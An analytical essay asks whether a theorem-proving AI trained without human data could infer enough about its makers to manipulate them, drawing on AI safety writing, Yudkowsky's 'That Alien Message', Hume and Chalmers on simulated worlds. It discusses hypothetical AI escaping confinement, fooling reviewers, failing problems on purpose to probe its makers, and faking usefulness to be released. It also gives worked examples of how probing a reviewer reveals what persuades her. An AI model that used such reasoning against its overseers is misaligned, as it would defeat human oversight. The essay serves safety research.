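# From inferring that creators exist to modeling them well enough to manipulate them

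## Knowing that makers exist and knowing how they behave

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about people, so they pick up a good deal about human psychology and institutions. A *domain-restricted system* learns only from a bounded subject such as mathematics or physics, and its developers leave out material about people. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, have proposed this restriction as a safeguard, because a system that knows nothing about people should find it hard to manipulate them. Whether the safeguard would work depends on how much such a system could infer about people on its own.

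Suppose a system is trained only to prove theorems. It receives a mathematical statement in a formal language and writes a candidate proof. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof if every step follows and rejects it otherwise, and training makes accepted proofs more likely. The system's data contain no names, history or ordinary prose. If it could nonetheless reason about its own situation and asked where its theorems come from, it might conclude that someone picked them. The people and organisations that build, train and oversee a system are its *makers*. A theorem prover could be certain that it has makers without knowing anything about what they would do if it behaved oddly.

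### Five levels of knowledge

The five levels below mark stages between those two kinds of knowledge. They are a working device and do not come from the literature. They describe what the theorem prover would know at each level and leave open whether it could get there, which has long been disputed.

1. The data have a source. Most well-formed statements of arithmetic are long, arbitrary and dull, yet the training set is full of statements about primes, groups and continuous functions. The prover knows that some process selected them.
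2. The source has purposes, and the system is a product of training. The problems get harder as the prover improves, and each accepted proof changes how it works afterwards. It knows that something is shaping it toward an end.
3. The makers have certain general traits. Proofs above some length never count, so the makers' computing power has limits. Whole branches of mathematics are thin or missing, so their science has reached a certain state and no further.
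4. People and institutions respond in typical ways. The prover knows, say, that tired reviewers skim the middle of a long proof, and that an organisation close to a deadline accepts results it would otherwise check.
5. Particular people and organisations respond in particular ways. The prover can predict that one reviewer will wave through any lemma labelled "routine", and that the laboratory employing her will restart a failed run sooner than investigate it.

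*Coarse inference* is a general conclusion about one's origin, such as "I am a trained artifact with overseers". It ends at level 3. An *actionable model* is knowledge of people or institutions detailed enough to predict how they will respond to a particular action. It begins at level 4 with *population knowledge*, which is knowledge of how people in general respond.

Coarse inference yields P(trait | data), the probability that the makers have some trait given the data, while an actionable model yields P(response | action), the probability that they respond in some way given an action. To choose action *a* over action *b* for the sake of a response *r*, a system has to determine which of P(*r* | *a*) and P(*r* | *b*) is larger. A prover that is sure its makers exist but has no information about how they react assigns the same value to both, so it has no reason to prefer either action as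 a way to get *r*.

The distinction between knowing that makers exist and knowing how they behave is slightly blurred. If the makers have limited computing power, they cannot check everything, so the prover can make the crude prediction that they will miss some flaws, though not which ones. A system can also do damage without knowing how its makers behave. A prover that found a bug in its checker could pass off false proofs without any concept of people. That would be a serious failure, but it wouldn't involve manipulating anyone.

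Writing on AI risk often groups the levels together. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines *situational awareness* as a system's skill at identifying which of its knowledge is relevant to itself and its context, and using that knowledge when it acts. The paper describes a spectrum from basic to advanced awareness. A highly aware system would know that it is a machine learning system running on physical hardware, and how humans will respond to its behavior in a range of situations. Grouping the two is reasonable for a model trained on internet text, since the same text describes neural networks and the people who build them. But the theorem prover might know that it is a trained system without knowing what its supervisors are looking for.

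### Manipulation, evidence and probing

*Manipulation* here means moving someone toward a chosen behavior by exploiting how they respond, without their informed agreement. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define the term, the most influential view instead equates manipulation with "hidden influence", which fits badly with guilt trips and other emotional pressure that can work openly. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) bases its definition on the manipulator's failure to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and uses this to distinguish manipulation from coercion and deception.

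Intent is an awkward concept to apply to AI systems. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that the possible notions of manipulation involve incentives, intent, harm and covertness, and they are concerned with systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. Under the test in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a system intends a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. A recommender system might have an incentive to make its users more predictable without planning to do so. The working definition therefore leaves out intent, so "exploiting how they respond" covers both deliberate schemes and habits that training happened to reward. For the same reason, a *human model* is any part of a system that explicitly or implicitly represents how people think, judge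 or behave, whether or not anyone could locate it and read its contents.

A system can learn about people from passive evidence or through interactive probing. *Passive evidence* is data that the system receives but did nothing to bring about, like the theorem prover's stock of theorems. *Interactive probing* means acting on someone, observing the response, and choosing the next action based on it. If a human reviewer read the proofs, the prover could submit one in a terse style and one in a chatty style, see which the reviewer accepted, and favor that style next time. The prover's exchanges with the proof checker are also interactive, but the checker is a program, so the prover learns only about that program.

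A less obvious case arises if the makers choose each new batch of problems after looking at the results on the last one. The new problems are then partly a response to what the prover did. A prover that failed easy problems on purpose to see what came next would be probing its makers, through a very narrow channel and without doing anything outside mathematics.

Reading about other people's probing is different again. Sales manuals, psychology experiments and transcripts of negotiations all report what somebody tried and what happened next. For the system that reads them they are passive evidence, since it did none of the trying, but they contain the results of interventions, which a list of theorems does not. A language model has taken in an enormous store of such records. If it steers people skilfully in its very first conversation, that is weak evidence about what the theorem prover could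 do, because the language model has inherited other people's experiments and the prover has none. (How far observation alone can take any learner is a question with formal answers of its own.)

In *fixed steering*, a system influences someone with a plan set in advance, so the plan has to be good from the start. In *adaptive steering*, the system revises its plan after each response, so it can begin with a poor model of the person and improve it as long as the person keeps responding.

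Which safeguard matters most depends on how a system could learn to model its makers. If a capable system could infer an actionable model from theorems alone, leaving people out of the data would do little good, and merely reading the system's proofs might be risky. If it has to probe, developers should worry most about how many exchanges it has with people and whether it ever finds out what they did with its output. If records of other people's probing could substitute for its own, filtering the data would be critical, since a stray archive of office email might supply information missing from thousands of theorems.

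### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge caution about designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rely on human models. Kumar was then at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. They use the term mostly for models of what people value or approve of, but also for imitations of other human thinking and behavior. They contrast these models with people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection.

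Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate the argument about audits with an example. Engineers ask an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They test it in a sandbox, first on made-up city data and then on stranger data, and the designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the engineers should go ahead depends on whether the AGI has a human model. A design that looks good probably is good if the AGI models only transit, but if it also models what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the reviewers at the expense of the passengers.

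Bayes' rule shows the size of the effect in an example with invented numbers. If half of all candidate designs are good, and nine in ten good designs and one in ten bad designs look good to the reviewers, then a design that passes review is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If a model of the reviewers lets the system make six in ten of its bad designs look good, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgment that is supposed to check them, so the audit is less independent. They compare the system to a student who prepares from past papers, which makes his mark weaker evidence of how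 well he knows the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant grant that a weaker form of the problem remains without human models. Over many rounds, engineers who reject flawed designs, debug the system and try again will favor versions whose flaws they fail to notice. This selects for systems that fool the engineers, even though no component of the system represents them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is milder than the pressure inside a system that optimizes directly against a human model, because it acts less often.

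The worry applies less to the theorem prover. Its checker verifies proofs without relying on human judgment, so a proof that passes is valid. The worry still applies where people have to judge, for instance, whether a formal statement captures the theorem they had in mind.

The other half of the case concerns bugs. The first AGI that anyone builds will probably differ from the intended design, so ideally all the designs near the intended one would be safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that this holds for systems with human models: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A good psychological model lets a system infer which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to different behavior. A system can use these inferences to help people or to manipulate them.

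"Close in design space" is an intuition without a defined measure, and it cannot be true of every system that contains information about people. A simple regression that predicts which burglaries the police will solve encodes something about burglars and detectives, but it is very far from a system that plans burglaries. The claim is much more plausible for systems that already search for plans, because they can use a prediction of someone's reaction directly in choosing what to do.

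The two authors are ambivalent about the theorem prover. They name theorem proving as an example of a well-specified, human-independent task, but they also concede that seemingly independent tasks give away at least a little about their origins in human motivations. They add that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them, especially if the designers tuned the puzzles to stand in for more human-centered problems. This is *leakage*, meaning information about people carried by data that is not about people, such as the choice of problems. The concession establishes that the prover's data contain some information about people, but not whether that information allows more than coarse inference. The data could reveal a lot about what puzzle-setters find interesting without revealing anything about how they react to a suspicious proof.

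### STEM AI and the behaviorist genie

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turns the caution into a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internals) to make sure that it is not modeling anything outside its sandbox. The theorem prover is a small example of this approach. Hubinger expects the approach to be safe because a model without complex models of human behavior could not trick people nearly as well as one that had them.

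The phrase "to nearly the same extent" makes this a comparative claim, and Hubinger is cautious about the rest. He thinks the best possible STEM AI, in the limit, would probably have goals that set it against humans, so safety would depend on keeping the model from reaching that point. The sandbox alone does not ensure this, because a model that considers only what is inside it could still create other models that consider what is outside. He also thinks that such a system might fold proteins or design nanotechnology, with enormous economic benefits, but could not help researchers align other AI systems with people, because its safety comes from not thinking about people.

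*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a related idea, an AI that avoids modeling minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. The entry considers an exception for the programmers. The AI might have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, but "not one good enough to psychologically manipulate the programmers". The design therefore assumes that an AI can know what its makers want without knowing how to manipulate them, and that somebody can work out where to set the limit. That may be hard, because the AI would need a reliable way to tell whenever it was modeling a human, including when it was modeling something else that humans had partly affected, such as a collection of theorems.

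A commenter below the entry doubts the whole approach for two reasons. First, developers would have to give up a massive amount of effectiveness for safety, and the commenter would be shocked if they did. Second, if a system is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way. The second objection seems stronger, but it concerns how far to rely on ignorance as a safeguard, not how long the ignorance would last.

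### How much modeling a task calls for

Garrabrant discussed the subject again with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, in February 2021. Shah objected to sorting systems into those that model humans and those that do not, and proposed a scale from 0 to 10 instead. He argued that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the task its developers want done, and much less on the source of the training feedback. For example, a system that learns physics from human teachers will mostly learn physics, while one that learns to sell things will learn about people whoever trains it.

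Garrabrant replied that feedback on results alone can be nearly independent of humans, since a prediction in physics is right or wrong whoever marks it, while feedback on the process, where people judge how the system reasoned, carries a lot of information about the judges. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (a number he said he had made up) and add perhaps 1% in a sales system, which would already have a lot of it. By this reasoning, the theorem prover is near the bottom of the scale while a proof checker marks its work, but it moves up if its makers hire mathematicians to grade its proofs for elegance, even if the theorems stay the same.

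Both men used a system's mutual information with humans as a rough guide to how much it models them. Taken literally, this measure sets too low a bar, because humans obey the laws of physics, and a system that knows only those laws already shares information with humans. A participant in the discussion suggested counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts, and Garrabrant agreed that he had not meant plain mutual information as the real test.

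By then Garrabrant had also revised what he meant by calling modeling "close" to manipulation. He still thought a system might slip from one into the other, but his main concern was now that an overseer looking inside the system could not tell them apart. He suggested that with twenty years of effort, people might learn to distinguish a machine thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a machine that models humans to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight. If Garrabrant is right, developers should stop a system well before it has any population knowledge, because that is the only point where they could identify a limit to enforce.

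An audience member raised a possibility that the five levels do not capture well. A system might reason about agents in general, and attack whoever was running its sandbox without ever learning that they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening, and he worried that any very powerful problem-solver might come to do it. From general knowledge about agents, the theorem prover could infer that makers with goals will tend to shut down a system that threatens those goals. That knowledge would be much less help in predicting the mistakes human makers make, which a manipulator needs to do.

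Shah's own fear about STEM AI depended on how intelligent the system was. He thought the approach was less risky for a system somewhat smarter than people than the leading alternative, in which humans teach a system how to break problems down and reason through them. He was far more afraid of it for an arbitrarily intelligent system. A system with goals may seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it could learn fast and then turn on them. In this scenario, the system develops its model of people late, after it has started learning about the outside world. Shah did not claim that the science problems already contained this model, or that the system could build it without access to anything else.

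## Thought experiments about inferring makers from scant data

The idea that a powerful enough mind could learn about its makers from very little data owes much to *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The story puts humanity in the position of an AI in a sealed box. The average IQ is 140, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and somebody outside the universe starts sending data. Yudkowsky wants to show how much a clever civilisation with plenty of time could learn from little data, so he chooses conditions that strongly favor passive inference. The story is also specific enough to show what the humans know about the senders at each stage.

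### The flickering stars

One night in the story, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one every 1005 milliseconds, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. The changes are evenly spaced only when seen from Earth, so whatever is causing them has timed them so that their light arrives here at regular intervals. The humans reach level 1 almost at once, since the data plainly have a source, and the aim at Earth hints at a purpose. Cautious thinkers don't want to go further. They point out that anyone able to rearrange a galaxy could have signalled with a big flashlight, so calling the pattern a message presumes a lot about whoever is behind it.

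The bits nearly repeat every 32 places and again every 16,384, so the humans treat each run of 16,384 bits, or 512 groups of 32, as one row of a picture. The first grid has 256 rows, takes about seven weeks to arrive, and contains 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, researchers show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well their models predict the other 224.

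A second grid arrives ten years later. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. Ten years after that, the third grid provides information about accelerations, which leads to a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected. By now the humans understand the physics of the pictured world well, but they know hardly more about the senders than they did in the first week.

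Millennia later, the humans realise that some of the objects in the pictures are extending tentacles, moving other objects around and making signs to teach humanity the word "rock". That takes the humans through level 2 and into level 3. The senders want to teach, are immensely powerful and aren't very bright. Evolutionary psychologists argue that such slow-witted creatures most plausibly evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genetic material and brain content, since that might still let them build a technological civilisation. The humans also become reasonably certain that their own universe is a simulation running on the aliens' computer.

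The psychologists then begin to guess how the aliens think and plan how to persuade them to let humanity out. This is an attempt at level 4 from passive evidence alone, but the evidence is now of a different kind, because it shows the aliens themselves, behaving in front of an audience they hope to teach. The theorem prover would have comparable data only if its makers sent it something like films of mathematicians at work.

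In Yudkowsky's story, another million years pass before the aliens explain how to signal back, and the humans learn about the aliens' psychology only after that. They spend thirty alien minutes learning it and talking their way onto the aliens' internet, and five more working out the network protocols. Later, now operating at level 5, they find one gullible individual, give it a plausible story and some counterfeit money, and get it to mix the vials that build their first machines.

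In Yudkowsky's story, three alien days correspond to half a billion human years, so one alien minute is about 116,000 years. The million years of watching took under nine alien minutes, while the thirty minutes of learning and persuasion took about 3.5 million years. So even in a story that people cite for the power of passive inference, the humans do most of their learning about alien minds once they can act and see what happens. Passive evidence gives them a plan to start from, and the plan works well enough. But Yudkowsky decides how his aliens respond, so the plan's success isn't evidence that a real one would work.

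### What a bit can carry

In the essay that surrounds the story, Yudkowsky states three limits on what anyone can learn from data. On average, a new bit eliminates at most half of the probability left on the remaining hypotheses. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. And a bit doesn't help in estimating another quantity if their correlation is "exactly zero" over all the worlds the reasoner thinks likely.

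The limit on how many hypotheses data can eliminate is very high. With *n* bits, a reasoner could in principle pick out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses, and a single grid has over four million bits. Yudkowsky objects to people who hear that a bound exists and assume it is low. His benchmark is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that would need infinite computing power. It considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all by Bayes' rule. For such a reasoner, even the faintest dependence between the data and some feature of the world is informative.

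The limit about zero correlation matters most for the theorem prover. Strictly, the condition should be independence, because two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. A bit is uninformative about a quantity *q* when P(*q* | bit) = P(*q*) for every value of *q* and of the bit. The prover's theorems surely depend on its makers' tastes, so they carry some information about the makers. But two groups of mathematicians could have exactly the same taste in theorems and still react differently to an odd proof, with one halting everything and the other ignoring it. Both would supply the same training set. The prover could tell which group had made it only if taste and temperament tended to go together in the worlds it considered probable, and greater intelligence wouldn't remove that limit.

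### Falling apples

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is a webcam pointed at a falling apple. He claims that by the third frame a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one. He adds that it might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass. A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023).

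titotal concedes that a first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. Two images in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal a solid object in three dimensions, because points near its center shift more than points near its edge, and some markings vanish around one side while others appear. A third frame makes theories of acceleration possible. After that, each frame mostly repeats what the earlier ones showed, and titotal asks what frame 2001 could add to the first 2000. More raw data doesn't help if it isn't useful. For example, in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records little more than a toy one. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans likewise learn almost nothing new from the fifth, sixth and seventh grids. They start learning a lot again only when much later frames show something different, the creatures with tentacles.

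Masses attract each other, but the apples would also look like evidence against this, because two apples of slightly different mass fall side by side at the same rate and don't visibly move toward each other. For two 100-gram apples half a meter apart, the attraction is only about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with roughly 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. Longer footage wouldn't necessarily average the breeze away, because wind isn't perfectly random, and two apples close together might alter the airflow so that it pushes them toward each other. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish had to isolate it deliberately, using a 160-kilogram ball, a specialized torsion balance and a cage to keep out wind and vibration.

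The camera might instead be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the frame, so a reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses has little reason to favor it. The scene might also be a simulation. For example, titotal illustrates the article with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics whose code includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

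The two are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that relativity would be on the list of hypotheses. The reply takes him to mean that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability and relativity a decent one, because what matters, on its view, is whether the knowledge could be used to achieve anything. Yudkowsky's literal claim is probably right, since mathematicians invented the geometry that relativity uses before physicists had a use for it. But a manipulator needs the stronger version, in which the hypotheses also get useful probabilities. A theorem prover that listed ten thousand possible psychologies for its makers, including the right one, would still need to know which of its actions was most likely to get the response it wanted.

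### How far the argument carries over to minds

The physics debate is an imperfect guide to psychology, which is harder to infer in some respects and easier in others. Yudkowsky relies on the laws of physics being "not that complicated in an absolute sense". They also hold everywhere, so any scene shows some of their effects. Human psychology is neither as simple nor as universal. It contains many details that could have turned out otherwise, and a reasoner that favors short hypotheses has no reason to arrive at them, so in this respect the theorem prover has a harder task than the AI watching the apple.

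In another respect the prover's task is easier. The pull between two apples barely affects how they fall, whereas the makers' minds are the main reason why the training set contains these theorems and not others. The prover therefore has a strong signal, but one that is hard to interpret. Suppose that the data contain many theorems about prime numbers. The makers may find primes beautiful, need them for codes, have found them easy to formalize, or have taken the theorems from an old textbook whose author liked primes. Each explanation implies something different about the makers. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by offering the makers a choice of topics, but the prover can't do this while it only receives data.

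A counterexample from online arguments over the falling apple makes the same point. Suppose someone hands you a megabyte of readings from a machine. The file compresses well, so it has structure, and you might discover that some four-byte value changes slowly from one record to the next. You still wouldn't know whether it was a distance or a temperature, and if it was the raw output of a thermometer, you might need a calibration table that isn't in the file. Defenders of the apple claim reply that a picture is different because simple geometry explains so much of it. A short program that traces rays of light through a scene would reproduce the pixels far better than one that paints flat shapes, so a patient alien could infer three-dimensional space from a grid of numbers. They may well be right about pictures, but a list of theorems seems closer to the machine readings. The prover might find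 a compact rule that predicts which theorems its makers will send next without knowing that the rule describes someone's taste.

The humans in Yudkowsky's story also have resources that the theorem prover lacks, including thousands of years of science and evolutionary psychologists who have spent their careers studying minds. When they guess that the tentacled creatures are trying to teach, they draw on their own experience of being taught. With all this prior knowledge, they have much more to reason from than half a megabyte of starlight.

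### The theorem prover that wonders about its theorems

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, a co-author of the paper on situational awareness. In the transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Alignment Difficulty* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that brains which evolved to hunt on the savannah quickly learned to do mathematics, so AIs trained on mathematics might quickly learn a range of other skills. Ngo doubts the comparison. He says that humans evolved in a harsh environment and in societies that rewarded seeking power, and that training a network on mathematics would push it much less toward seeking power.

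Another passage in the dialogue suggests that science involves inferring the causes of one's sensory experience, and that mathematics might be impossible to separate from such inference. In a comment under the transcript, a reader asked whether the idea was roughly that a model trained to superintelligence on a set of theorems would try to work out where they came from and why these ones were chosen. In the reader's scenario, the distribution of the theorems would contain plenty of hints about the process that selected them, and from that process the model would infer that it is an AI in training on Earth.

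The answer was that it would depend on how much of a superintelligence the model was and how its developers had implemented it, and that it wouldn't be surprising if somebody got far superhuman theorem-proving from a mind that didn't generalize beyond theorems. In comments on a document that Ngo wrote shortly after the conversation, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of primes, before any AI ends the world. This suggests that he doesn't think great mathematical ability has to come with dangerous abilities of other kinds.

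The answer assumed that the theorems are the traditional sort, not real-world computations restated as theorems. Almost any computation can be restated this way. "This program, given this input, produces this output" is a mathematical statement, and if the program is a language model such as GPT-4, the full statement includes all the numbers that make up the model. A prover that studied those numbers would be studying a compressed record of an enormous amount of human writing. Restricting a system to formal statements limits only the form of its data, so developers still have to check what the statements are about.

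The reader's scenario has two steps, and both could fail. The prover has to ask about its origins, which a narrow system might never do, and its data have to contain an answer. Yudkowsky's point about savannah hunters bears only on the first step, because the hunters' descendants had teachers, paper and years of practice to help them learn mathematics. A system able to learn about people still needs something to learn from. Even if both steps succeed, "an AI in training, on planet Earth" is a coarse inference, and nobody in the exchange claimed that the prover would also learn how its trainers respond to anything.

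### From physics to psychology by way of evolution

Someone might still hope that the prover could derive psychology from first principles, by working out the laws of physics, then the conditions on a suitable planet, then how life evolves there, and finally how the resulting creatures think. Yudkowsky describes an idealized version of this as the theoretical limit on inference. A reasoner with infinite computing power would simulate all possible universes with simple physics and look for those containing an Earth where the stars flickered in the observed order. The prover would instead look for universes in which somebody assembles exactly its set of theorems.

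This would take far too much computation for a prover with finite resources. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when developers could afford to train AI that transforms society. Its "evolution anchor" is the total computation that nervous systems have performed from the earliest animals with neurons to modern humans, which Cotra puts at around 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. A supercomputer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three quadrillion years to do that many. That figure covers one run of history and excludes simulating the bodies, weather and chemistry around the nervous systems.

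The computation required doesn't by itself rule out the first-principles route, because a clever reasoner can take shortcuts. The evolutionary psychologists in Yudkowsky's story ask what sort of evolution could produce creatures that are both dim and technologically advanced, without simulating anything. The harder problem is that many species fit the same physics. Earth alone has produced ants, octopuses, wolves and humans, and evolution might have gone differently with small changes in its early history. A simulation of a planet like Earth would produce some assortment of animals, but there's no reason to expect the people who run the prover to be among them.

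When the story first appeared, its readers argued about this using the example of a video of a falling rock. One doubted that an AI could deduce its makers' psychology from the video, because many different alien species could have recorded it. Another replied that the video would reveal a lot, including facts about the planet and the makers' eyesight. The doubter agreed that such facts would narrow the possibilities somewhat, but thought the AI would still have little idea which manipulation strategy to choose. Creatures that breathe oxygen, see three primary colors and live on a planet of a certain size could have all sorts of minds, unless evolution converges very strongly on one kind.

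In symbols, let *D* be the prover's data and let *s* range over the kinds of makers that it considers possible. Its prediction of a response *r* to an action *a* is then a weighted average:

P(*r* | *a*, *D*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *D*) × P(*r* | *a*, *s*)

The prover can make a useful prediction without knowing which kind of maker it faces if nearly all the remaining kinds would react to *a* alike. When their reactions would conflict, the average is a poor guide to what the real makers will do. Nearly all might react alike in some very general matters. For example, most makers who build a machine for a purpose will presumably be pleased when it serves that purpose and want to look into it when it stops. Such agreement is much less likely in cases like the skimmed page or the rushed deadline, which depend on how these particular creatures get tired and organize their work.

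### Hume on how little an artifact reveals

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Cleanthes argues that the world must have an intelligent designer because it resembles a machine. In Part V, the sceptic Philo grants this for the sake of argument and asks what it would tell us about the designer. Someone who admires a fine ship may think highly of its carpenter, then find that he is a dull workman who copied others, in a trade that improved slowly through trial and error. Many people build a ship, so perhaps several gods made the world. For all Cleanthes can tell, the world might be an infant god's botched first attempt or the work of a senile one. Philo concludes that someone who reasons this way can perhaps say that the world arose from something like design, but "beyond that position he cannot ascertain one single circumstance".

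Of the five levels, Philo grants level 1 and perhaps some of level 2, and denies the rest. His view is probably too pessimistic for the theorem prover. Cleanthes has one finished world to reason from, whereas the prover has a large collection of separate choices and sees the problems get harder as it improves. From these it could learn something about its makers' limits and the state of their mathematics. But the ship example also explains why inference from artifacts usually works as well as it does. An archaeologist who picks up a flint scraper can say what its maker was trying to do because she has hands, has seen animal hides and knows what people want from them. Most of what she knows about the maker comes from this background rather than from the flint, and the prover has no such background.

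### Simulated worlds with the door shut

Hume's characters disagree about whether their world has a designer, but the simulated worlds that David Chalmers considers in *The Singularity* (2010) certainly have one. Chalmers asks whether people could safely develop advanced AI inside a simulated environment, watch how it behaves, and only then decide whether to give it access to the real world. His ideal is a "leakproof" world from which nothing can escape. He concludes that such a world is impossible, or at least pointless, because the AI is useful only if people observe it, and observing it lets information out and affects the observers.

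The people outside must therefore also stop information from getting in. They shouldn't talk to the AI or give it human texts. Chalmers says a superintelligence with such texts could easily model much of our psychology, and could then act in ways that led its observers to let it out. Some information gets in anyway, because people designed the simulated world and its inhabitants can draw inferences from the design. He recommends minimizing quirks and any hint that the world was designed. In a footnote he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who look for evidence of design that reveals their creators' weaknesses. He thinks a superintelligence might find clues the designers missed, and that even without any it might devise ways out just by considering that various sorts of designers might exist.

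He doesn't explain how an inhabitant would get from a quirk to an escape plan. An inhabitant that noticed some odd rounding in its physics might find a software bug and escape through it, with no more understanding of people than a theorem prover that exploits a bug in its proof checker. To manipulate the creators, it would need to find weaknesses in their judgment, and a rounding error reveals little about those except that the creators cut corners.

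Acting on "the bare possibility" of designers is more troubling, because it requires no detailed knowledge of them. Chalmers notes that an AI that can talk to people could tell them it would cure diseases and end poverty if they let it out. An AI cut off from people wouldn't know which diseases we have, but it could try to be visibly useful, since most makers want something from what they make. Here the weighted average above favors one action across many kinds of makers. Whether that action is manipulation depends on what the AI intends to do afterwards. Makers who release a system because it really is useful are acting on a true belief. But if the system is only pretending to share their aims, it is exploiting a crude but possibly accurate prediction about them.

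Inferences from design can also go wrong. To save computing power, programmers might simulate a world's physics and run its inhabitants' minds as separate processes. Chalmers points out that when the inhabitants examined their own bodies, they would find no brains, and would probably become Cartesian dualists, who believe that mind and matter are distinct substances. Their conclusion would be understandable and partly right, but they would learn nothing from it about the programmers, who were only trying to save computing power. A quirk has many possible explanations, and the inhabitants can't ask which is true.

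Chalmers thinks it is almost certainly hopeless to confine a superintelligence as far above us as we are above mice. But he expects that people could watch earlier systems, including those moderately smarter than any human, without losing control, at least initially, provided they avoided communicating with them and built no exits into the simulated world. He would use simulated worlds for this reason, even though they aren't foolproof.

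In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes using confinement to develop AI. Developers would model AI on the brain's mechanisms for empathy and altruism, and test successive designs in a "simbox", a simulated world whose inhabitants know nothing of ours. The developers would watch how the inhabitants treated one another and refine the designs accordingly.

Chalmers's objection applies directly, since a simbox is full of design choices that its inhabitants could notice. If they suspected that somebody was watching, their kindness to one another would also be weaker evidence of their character, because they might be performing. A defender could answer that the first inhabitants worth testing would be about as clever as humans, who have spent millennia looking for signs of a designer in their own world without settling whether there is one. This seems a fair answer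 for systems at that level, though it gets weaker as they improve.

The simbox has a further difficulty that the theorem prover doesn't, because its test requires the inhabitants to live in a society. They make requests, tell lies, get caught and try again, and so learn by trial and error how minds like theirs respond. If Cannell's designs succeed in resembling human brains, those minds will also resemble ours. An inhabitant could therefore know a great deal about how creatures like its makers behave without knowing that the makers exist, whereas the theorem prover may work out that it has makers while knowing nothing about how they behave. One careless quirk in the simulation might reveal the makers, and the inhabitant could then use what it had learned about such minds on them.

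## Formal results on what observation alone can determine

In a thought experiment, the author decides how much the reasoner learns. Probability theory and machine learning theory give firmer answers, at least for simple cases. Some results limit what any learner can determine, however clever it is, while others only concern how much computing time it would take to find the answer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

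By Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing some data equal the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the data are under the first hypothesis than under the second. When items of data are independent, their ratios multiply.

Suppose the theorem prover starts out thinking that its problems are a thousand times more likely to be random than to have been chosen by someone with purposes. Each problem is slightly more interesting than a random one would be, and favors "chosen" by 1.1 to 1. A single problem like this means almost nothing. But after 73 of them the odds are about even, and after 100 they are

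(1 / 1000) × 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,

or 14 to 1 in favor of a chooser. Much depends on the problems being independent. If they all come from one textbook, they share features that should count only once. If the hundred problems are worth only twenty independent ones, the odds are still about 150 to 1 against a chooser.

Now suppose a human reader will judge the prover's work, and the prover starts with even odds on whether examples or proofs persuade her. Its data contain only proofs, and the makers would have collected the same ones whatever this reader liked. Both hypotheses therefore predict the data equally well. Each item has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the odds are still 1 to 1 after 10,000 items or any larger number.

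The prover then sends the reader one argument built on examples. Suppose she accepts it with probability 0.9 if examples persuade her and 0.3 if proofs do. Her acceptance moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of examples, while a refusal moves them to 7 to 1 in favor of proofs, because she refuses with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. If she prefers examples, about six trials are typically enough to reach 100 to 1.

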